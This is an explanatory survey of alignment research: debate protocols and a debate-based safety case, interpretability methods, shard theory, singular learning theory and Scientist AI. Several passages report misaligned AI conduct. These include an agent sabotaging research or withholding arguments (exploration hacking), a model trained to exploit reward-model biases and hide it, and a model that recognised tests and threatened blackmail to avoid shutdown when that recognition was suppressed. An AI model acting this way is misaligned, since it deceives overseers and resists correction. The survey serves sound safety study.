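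Bob can also cheat by doubting a true claim. He must then either keep up his doubts until a human judge contradicts them or change his estimates partway, which exposes the inconsistency. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice wins more when she catches him than she has lost so far.

She can still lose if her argument is delicate, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every subclaim and a lot on the conclusion. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, for some small number ρ. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. Two of those eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needed all twelve studies to be right, a single error would overturn it and ρ would be 12.

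That difference affects how much training is needed, because the number of debates required to get a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Over five rounds, ρ^d is about 1,000 when ρ is 4 and about 250,000 when ρ is 12. Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims in each round. It includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

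If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this makes the method less useful but not less safe, since the rules still stop a dishonest Alice from winning on average. The guarantee for an honest Alice also requires her to know the answer to every subclaim. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and it constructs him from the true answers. Developers wouldn't have those answers, so they would have to hope that training produced such a Bob some other way.

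An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it, and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

### A safety case with gaps

Even a sound protocol would be only part of the reason for trusting an AI system. A safety case gives the whole argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a paper, and loses its working state when staff reset the machines. Developers train it by debate, continue that training while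 it is in use, and run more debates to check each paper.

The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Its error rate stays low while it is in use.
4. A few errors can't cause a disaster in this setting.

The first claim fails if the agent engages in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might always withhold a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap.

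For the second claim, they have no evidence yet that real research questions are stable, and they expect reliable human judgements to be one of the hardest parts to get. Random mistakes should average out over training, but shared biases won't. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a debater could use one term in different senses in different subclaims. Some sound judgements, such as which experiment is worth running, may also be hard to defend step by step. In experiments with language-model debaters, including those by Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, debate has so far helped judges mainly when the debaters had information that the judges lacked.

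The last two claims work only where serious harm requires many bad actions. If one action could be disastrous, retraining the agent afterwards would come too late. Buhl and colleagues accept that this probably rules out the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that a less dangerous system could do alignment research under these conditions, but they conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

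*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases of this kind more generally. It argues that engineers in safety-critical industries use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers tend to use them to justify a system they have already built. This criticism applies only partly to the sketch, because the sketch specifies how to train the agent as well as how to use it. But it names three dangers (sabotaged research, malicious code and the agent's escape) and works through only the first.

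### Irving's moves, and who stayed with debate

Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, then OpenAI, then DeepMind, where he led teams that built the company's first large language models and co-wrote the paper on doubly-efficient debate. He later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and in 2026 he left to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit that treats debate as one of several approaches that might work. Resolution warned in its launch post that debate is useless if practical training can't reach the safe outcomes the theory describes.

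After Irving left OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano continued the research there with their experiments, but both later left too. In 2025, Arb Research listed no debate team among the company's safety groups. Google DeepMind did have a team for "amplified oversight", its name for this kind of work, and Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, who co-wrote the paper on prover-estimator debate, were still there in July 2026. Sam Bowman was leading alignment evaluations at Anthropic by 2025. He had earlier made debate between AIs with a human moderator his research group's main agenda, as he explained in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*.

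The UK institute lost its chief scientist to Resolution, along with Jacob Pfau and others from its alignment team. The theory had also attracted people outside these organisations, including Chen at Berkeley and Li and Xun at the University of Texas at Austin.

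## Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from the numbers inside a neural network, how the network produces its output. Success would give people evidence about an AI system that doesn't depend on what the system tells them. Chris Olah began this line of work at Google Brain, continued it at OpenAI, and has led it at Anthropic since co-founding the company in 2021. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind became a second centre. In 2025 the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and researchers now disagree about how much understanding to aim for.

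### Features, circuits and superposition

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, with one from each neuron, and the next layer calculates a new list from them. Researchers can read all of these numbers, but because few neurons have a single clear meaning, they look for features, which are directions in the space of possible activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. The further the activations extend in the direction for "liver injury", the more strongly the network represents that concept. A circuit is a group of features in successive layers and the connections through which they strengthen or weaken one another.

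In 2020, Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI published *Circuits*, a series of articles mostly about InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. One of the network's neurons responds to cars. Its strongest inputs come from neurons that respond to windows in the upper part of an image patch and to wheels in the lower part, so the connections can be read as a rule for recognising a car. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs.

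The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a network with two neurons must represent three concepts: liver injury, the French language and rhyme. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, namely (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the corresponding number in that concept's direction, adds the results and treats a negative total as 0.

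| What the text contains | Activations | Liver injury | French | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Liver injury and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one concept is present. When two are present, each appears at half strength, and when all three are present, the network represents none of them. But if each concept occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in only about 3 texts in 10,000, so the network can represent a third concept with very little error. The scheme does make neurons harder to interpret one by one, because the second neuron rises for French and falls for rhyme.

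### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three concepts from the two numbers, without a list of concepts to start from. It is a second, smaller network, and researchers train it like this:

1. They run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one layer.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e). ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and each entry of f gives the strength of one feature.
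3. A decoder turns f back into an approximation of the activations, x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature.
4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the features.

The example shows why the penalty is necessary. If x is (1, 0), the code (1, 0, 0) reconstructs it exactly. So does (2, 1, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first code and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only one concept. The penalty also biases the autoencoder towards understating the concept. The code (0.95, 0, 0) has an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, for a total of 0.0975, slightly less than the total of 0.1 for (1, 0, 0).

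Anthropic's first large result was *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in its Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2023. The paper applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024 Olah's team scaled up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge, which showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour and didn't merely accompany it.

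The method has two persistent problems. Researchers choose the length of the code, and a longer code splits features. A short code might have one feature for liver injury, while a longer one has separate features for injuries from drugs, from alcohol and in animals. Neither set of features is the correct one, and someone monitoring one of the narrower features could miss an injury that activates another.

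The reconstruction also leaves an unexplained error. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0% if the autoencoder always outputs the average activations and 100% if it reconstructs them perfectly. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it was at least 65%. Nobody knew whether the unexplained part was noise or contained something important, such as a feature too rare for the autoencoder to learn.

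### Circuit tracing

A list of a network's features doesn't explain how one feature leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing these connections, *Circuit Tracing* by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. Both use attribution graphs, which estimate, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word.

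Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to complete as a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, so it had a rhyme in place before writing the words that led up to it. When the model added two numbers, one group of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one. That explanation was wrong, which nobody could have established from the text alone.

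The graphs take a lot of work to read, and the researchers estimated that the graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaced the sparse code with ordinary English. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method while on Anthropic's fellowship programme. One copy of the language model receives activations from a single point in a text and writes a short description of them. A second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the first copy to write descriptions that lead to a small squared error in the reconstruction, and the second copy learns to reconstruct more accurately.

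Both copies are first trained on summaries written by another Claude model, which brings the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4. Further training raises it to 0.6–0.8. The reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers tested for this by shuffling, paraphrasing and translating the descriptions. These changes reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

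They also repeated the couplet test on Claude Opus 4.6. They edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

The method somewhat resembles the reporter that ARC wanted for its vault problem, but people don't have to supply correct answers, because the descriptions are tested against the activations. This is a weak test of truth. The descriptions often include made-up details about the text the model is reading. On average, deleting a true claim hurts the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to verify individual claims. The model writing the description could also draw conclusions that the original activations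 didn't contain.

The researchers therefore check descriptions against other evidence. In one case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this: a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

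The clearest practical test is an auditing game. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the paper's method and less than 3% without it. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but not for reward-model bias.

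Cost is another limit. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so reading every point in a text becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens.

### The "global workspace"

In July 2026 Anthropic published a cheaper method that produces lists of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the final layer, at the current word and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J_ℓ for each layer ℓ. For activations h, the lens is

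lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm rescales the activations, W_U is the model's own table for converting final activations into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point.

Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens partway through the model's layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

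About 25 of these word patterns are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that small combinations of these patterns can produce. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance at any layer. To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest, the researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They then swapped in another sport, using different parts of the model's representation of it, and counted how often the new sport became one of the model's five most likely answers.

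| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept's variance | New item in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| The word pattern from the lens | – | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| The part outside it | about 93% | 5% |

Judging by these figures, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction could explain 90% of the variance and still miss most of what determines the model's answer to a question like this.

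Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another experiment, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but continued the passage in good Spanish.

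They also applied the lens to a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test. Suppressing a pattern puts the model in a state that ordinary text might never produce, so the experiment can't show how often it would blackmail someone in a real case.

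The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The comparison with the brain, from which the paper takes the term "global workspace", is also incomplete. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcome the result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). But they say the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that they see in brains has yet to be fully demonstrated in language models. In the same collection, Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model whose parameters are public. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for exploring the internals of neural networks, has since released tools for the J-space and an improved lens.

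### DeepMind's negative results

Nanda worked on Olah's team at Anthropic, then studied small networks independently before moving to Google DeepMind, where he leads the language-model interpretability team. In 2024 the team spent much of its time on sparse autoencoders. János Kramár and his colleagues published two new designs, one of them partly to correct autoencoders' tendency to understate how strongly features are active, and released a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

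In 2025 Lewis Smith and others on the team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, recognising user requests that had a harmful purpose. The standard tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight fitted to labelled examples, adds the results and reports a match if the total is high enough. The team compared this with the same kind of classifier fitted to a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The standard probes performed better on unfamiliar data. The team had expected the opposite, because a classifier built from meaningful concepts should be less likely to depend on accidental patterns in the training examples. The team published the work as negative results and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

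The experiment tested a task for which researchers already had a label. It didn't test whether sparse autoencoders could find a problem nobody had thought to look for, and the team still considered them useful for discovery.

The larger change came that December, when Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had judged their earlier work by the wrong measure. They had made autoencoders more accurate for a given number of active features, but couldn't say how much accuracy they needed or what greater accuracy would let anyone do. They felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether the method could make any set of activations understandable.

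Nanda and colleagues now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a proxy task, an objective test on which success would convince them they had made progress. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or fitting a probe, and design a new one only if those fail.

Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction that represented being in an evaluation, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This didn't require a full account of the network.

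### Differences of method and of goal

Anthropic and DeepMind both want interpretability to help find dangerous behaviour before a model is released. Both use probes and steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations to change its behaviour. They differ in how much they invest in new general-purpose tools. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still included new work on sparse autoencoders in June, while DeepMind's rule would first require evidence that simpler tools had failed.

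The best argument for Anthropic's approach comes from an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder on these conversations and saw references to Russian long before the model wrote any. This led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. A probe for "the user is really Russian" might also have worked, but nobody had a reason to build one.

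The teams differ in their goals. Nanda's team no longer pursues complete reverse-engineering, though they don't rule out that it could work and don't ask others to stop. Gurnee and colleagues still look for general principles of how a model organises its processing, which no single safety task would have required. But researchers don't divide neatly by company. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their method as non-mechanistic because it can't show which part of the activations produced a description. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists one of their co-authors, Samuel Marks of Anthropic, alongside Nanda under pragmatic interpretability.

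Some critics think that the pragmatic programme gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if researchers compare every method with simple tools that never look inside the model, they will drop work that explains something in favour of work that scores well. It also argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace their explanations and they may invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. The auditing game is evidence against the second half of that argument, since the descriptions helped even though many of their details were false.

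In a comment on DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that asking in advance how research will pay off steers people away from fundamental discoveries, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have answered that question. One reply was that most progress comes from smaller steps, and that many researchers believe such steps can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

### Hendrycks's criticism

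Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the change came years late. Commenting on the same post, he thanked Nanda for announcing it openly, but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the approach's long dominance on a "genius worship culture" around Olah. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. In a 2025 article with Laura Hiscott, he had argued that a large network is too complex to reduce to mechanisms that people can follow, and that researchers should study its overall patterns of representation instead.

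Nanda partly concedes this. Introducing a podcast interview with him, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. But Nanda and his colleagues don't accept that the work was wasted, and they point to partial successes such as the correction to the Sonnet 4.5 tests. Anthropic had another when it used its 2026 methods in safety audits of Opus 4.6 and found problems that weren't apparent from the model's written output. None of this shows that complete reverse-engineering is possible. Steering and the Jacobian lens both work on whole patterns of activity, much as Hendrycks recommends, so their success supports his positive proposal as well as the school's record.

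His charge about Olah is harder to test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has co-authors from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several other institutions, so by then the agenda had support well beyond one person's team. Hendrycks could reply that such wide support is what he was complaining about. Whatever drew researchers to the subject, the most damaging evidence against sparse autoencoders came from a DeepMind team that had spent a year building them.

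## Four agendas that began with one or two researchers

Mechanistic interpretability spread well beyond Chris Olah's team, but four other agendas have stayed closer to the people who started them. All four concern what training produces inside a system. John Wentworth studies which concepts a learner acquires. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope asked which drives it acquires, and Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland look for when new structure forms during training. Yoshua Bengio wants to train a system that understands the world and has no drives of its own.

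### Natural abstractions

Wentworth expects different learners in the same world to arrive at much the same concepts, an idea he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. If he is right, a capable AI probably has its own concept of "the diamond is still in the vault", and researchers could look for it inside the model. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) presents the hypothesis as part of a larger plan to understand agency in anything from bacteria to financial markets.

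Wentworth defines an abstraction as the information about one part of the world that still matters far away. Someone who measured every molecule at the left end of a sealed tank of gas could predict the temperature at the right end, because a gas that has settled down has the same temperature throughout, but could predict almost nothing about individual molecules there. In an example from Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the strongest pattern linking distant variables is about 5,000 times as strong as the next, so a single number captures nearly everything that matters at that distance.

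Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into two conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two regions of the gas, and let T be a summary, such as the temperature:

1. Given T, the regions are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | T) = P(X₁ | T) × P(X₂ | T).
2. Either region alone is enough to work out T.

They call a summary that meets both conditions a natural latent. Suppose Alice describes the gas by its temperature, while Bob uses some other summary that meets the first condition. If they make the same predictions about the two regions, Alice can always calculate her summary from Bob's. Bob's summary must contain the temperature because the two regions have it in common, and they would still be correlated given his summary if he left it out. Alice can be sure of calculating her summary from any summary Bob might use only if she can calculate it from each region alone,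 because Bob could use the full state of either region as his summary.

The theorem still works if the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. They nearly always have the same majority, unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen one batch therefore has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average about the other's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

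This shows that natural latents are translatable, but not that a learner will find them. As evidence that learners do converge, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must already have singled out most of the things it could mean. Neural networks contain many concepts that people recognise, and networks trained separately often develop similar internal representations. But today's networks learn from text and photographs that people made, so these similarities may come from that shared source. Wentworth and Lorell also argue informally that a system with limited capacity should tend to use a natural latent, because it is the smallest summary that accounts for what two regions share.

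Most everyday concepts fit the conditions less neatly than temperature does. A commenter on an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, also called *Natural Latents*, objected that no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. "Dog" therefore fails the second condition if the parts are atoms. Using larger parts helps, as the commenter accepted, though not in every case. Wentworth and Lorell do the same with dice, where treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500 gives a much better guarantee than treating each roll as a separate part. They also accept that some systems have no natural latent. A harder problem for alignment is that the theorem assumes both agents divide the world into the same parts, and an AI with very different concepts might not.

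The agenda is still small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that it has one to ten full-time researchers. The related work it lists includes Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, called condensation, and a paper on levels of abstraction by Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant (the first author of *Logical Induction*) and others.

### Shard theory

Turner and Pope met at Oregon State University in early 2022. Turner's doctoral research was about why AI systems might seek power. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira that in late 2021 he had put the chance of disaster at 80–85% if anyone built AGI. Pope's drafts made Turner reconsider how hard alignment was.

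Their theory, which they published later that year, is that reinforcement learning gives a system many drives, each active only in some situations. They call these drives shards. A baby who enjoys some juice becomes more likely to repeat whatever thoughts led to drinking it, such as "reach for the juice in front of me". In time the baby develops a drive that becomes active when juice is nearby, and other drives form in other situations. Turner and Pope thought adult values grow out of many such drives, and an AI's values might too.

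The argument rests on what reward does during training. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm changes the network's parameters after each action by

α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. If R is 1, the action becomes more likely in similar situations, and if R is 0, nothing changes. Reward strengthens whatever the network was already doing, and the network may never represent reward. AIXI plans to maximise future reward, but a network that has never pressed a reward button has not been trained to press it.

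Turner's team looked for shards in a network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese always in or near the top right corner, so the network could get its reward by steering toward either the cheese or the corner. In 2023 Turner's team put the cheese elsewhere. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was close to the point where the two routes divided.

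About halfway through the network, the team found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. When the researchers raised a single activation in one of these grids, the mouse often headed for the matching place in the maze, although there was no cheese there. They also computed the difference between the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. When they removed this difference while the network was running, without any retraining, the mouse largely ignored the cheese but still went to the corner.

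The same subtraction worked on a language model. Turner and his colleagues took GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and subtracted its activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". When they added a multiple of the difference as the model continued "I hate you because", it wrote a declaration of love. Nina Panickssery led a later paper, co-written by Turner, that averaged the difference over many pairs of examples to make Llama 2 more or less likely to flatter its users. This was early work on steering, which Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment later made famous.

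The maze results fit shard theory well, but the team chose a network whose training had never separated the cheese from the corner, so it was likely to have two drives. The results can't show how often training produces several drives, or whether those drives last. A more capable system could notice that its drives conflict and resolve the conflict, perhaps by settling on a single goal that nobody intended. Turner responded to this concern in a 2022 thought experiment about training an AI to value diamonds. He argued that a drive strong enough to shape the AI's plans would also shape its plans for changing itself. The AI would foresee which changes would leave it indifferent to diamonds and avoid them. This is plausible if the drive is active whenever the AI thinks about its own future, but the maze network can't be used to test it because the network doesn't reason about its drives.

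Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI and then spent two and a half years at Google DeepMind. In January 2025, he and his colleagues there reported on an attempt to steer Gemini models. Trained steering vectors had improved the models' scores by more than 10% on a test of whether they repeat common misconceptions. After an update to Gemini, careful prompting did just as well, and the team ended the project. Arb Research's review also lists Turner under two newer lines of work. In one, researchers ask a model to misbehave during training so that it won't learn to do so unasked. In the other, they study whether stories about hostile AI in the training data make models more hostile. The review mentions shard theory only as a topic related to character training, which shapes the personality a model shows users.

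Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 for reasons unrelated to his research. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes months of trying to keep the company from selling AI to the US military without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page alternative with contract language and oversight rules. More than 250 employees signed a petition he organised, according to his *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, but Google signed the contract. He now works independently. He told Shapira that technical alignment had gone "pretty awesome", that AI was developing too quickly, and that he wouldn't call the current approach safe.

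### Singular learning theory

The maze team studied a trained network, whereas Murfet and Hoogland want to know when a network acquires its internal structure. Their programme, called developmental interpretability, uses a theory that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. They claim that important structures form in phase transitions, relatively sudden changes like water freezing. If developers could detect these transitions, they might be able to intervene while a dangerous behaviour was forming. *Announcing Timaeus* (Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced an organisation to pursue this research, with Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, as research director.

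Watanabe's central quantity is the free energy of a group of similar parameter settings:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example for the best setting in the group, and log is the natural logarithm. The learning coefficient λ measures how complex the solution is. A Bayesian learner gives each group a weight proportional to e^(−F), so the group with the lowest free energy F gets the most weight.

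In a simple statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network it is usually much lower, because many changes to the parameters leave the behaviour the same. λ also describes how much the parameters can vary around a solution without raising the loss much. Halving the acceptable extra loss shrinks the volume of acceptable settings by a factor of about 2^λ, which is 1,024 when λ is 10 and about 10^15 when λ is 50.

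Suppose a network could learn a complex solution with a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50, or a simple one with a loss of 0.102 and a λ of 10. The simple solution has the lower free energy until n reaches about 248,000, where the complex solution's advantage in loss, 0.002n, equals its extra complexity penalty, 40 log n.

| Training examples | Free energy, complex solution | Free energy, simple solution |
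|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,461 | 1,112 |
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 10,315 |
| 248,000 | 25,421 | 25,420 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 102,138 |

The change is abrupt. A Bayesian learner favours the simple solution by about 100 to 1 with 1% fewer examples than at the crossover, and the complex one by the same odds with 1% more.

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so Edmund Lau and colleagues developed a way to estimate it in 2023. They let the parameters drift at random around their trained values, with a pull back towards those values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The estimate is that rise multiplied by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples, an average rise of 0.001 gives a λ of about 72.

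Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues used this method in 2024 on a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They used changes in the estimate to divide its training into stages, and compared these with what the model could do at the time. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, and then learned longer common phrases. Later it formed induction heads, components that continue a sequence from earlier in the text. If "Laura Chen" occurs early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Chen" after the next "Laura". A follow-up study estimated λ separately for each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. These estimates could distinguish induction heads from heads that store common phrases.

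In 2025 Garrett Baker and colleagues made another measurement on a model of the same size. They calculated how each component would respond if the training data shifted slightly, for example towards legal text or computer code. The pattern of responses again separated the induction heads from those that handle phrases. These results show that the theory can pick out real structure in a language model. They are easier to trust because other researchers had already discovered induction heads, but a developer looking for a dangerous habit would have no earlier discovery to check the results against.

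The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, whereas developers train networks by making many small adjustments to a single set of parameters. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in a toy model of superposition. Both tended to move from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss, and passed through some of the same intermediate solutions. This supports using the theory as a guide to ordinary training, at least in very small networks.

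When van Wingerden and colleagues launched Timaeus, the strongest criticism they knew of was that phase transitions might be too rare to matter for alignment. They replied that finding out was one of their main priorities, and that they would start with small systems where they could prove that transitions occur. The stages in the 3-million-parameter model are encouraging, but a model that size can acquire few abilities.

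Timaeus has since joined Geoffrey Irving's Resolution, and Murfet has given up his tenured post. Resolution describes his programme as one of the few in alignment to connect pure theory with practical uses in models of a billion parameters. Resolution's founders also say that the theory might show developers when to intervene in training, but that developers would still need another method, such as debate, to decide what behaviour to train.

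### Scientist AI

Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts its initial funding at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts it at $40 million. LawZero is designing a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate what is true without having any goals.

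Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think today's training methods create goals by accident. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. RLHF then rewards it for the effect its answers have on people. Their alternative has three parts:

1. Software rewrites the training data so that claims are separate from facts. "The manufacturer stated in March that the drug is safe" becomes a record of what the manufacturer stated. Whether the drug is safe remains an open question.
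2. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that any statement is true, given all of this evidence. It can also generate possible explanations and average over them.
3. Separate code decides what to do with the Predictor's estimates. Any planning or action takes place in this code, which people can inspect.

The second part must satisfy a condition called consequence invariance. Training may depend only on the fixed data and the Predictor's starting assumptions, not on what happens after somebody uses a prediction. If a false answer about the drug pleased a doctor, that would not affect training.

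Bengio also separates claims from facts to address the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In ARC's vault example, the reporter might learn to give the answer a person would believe. A doctor using Scientist AI could instead ask directly whether the drug is safe, using the form that the training data reserves for facts. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that this isn't a full solution, because the Predictor may fail to reveal some of its latent knowledge, but he argues that people could trust its confident answers.

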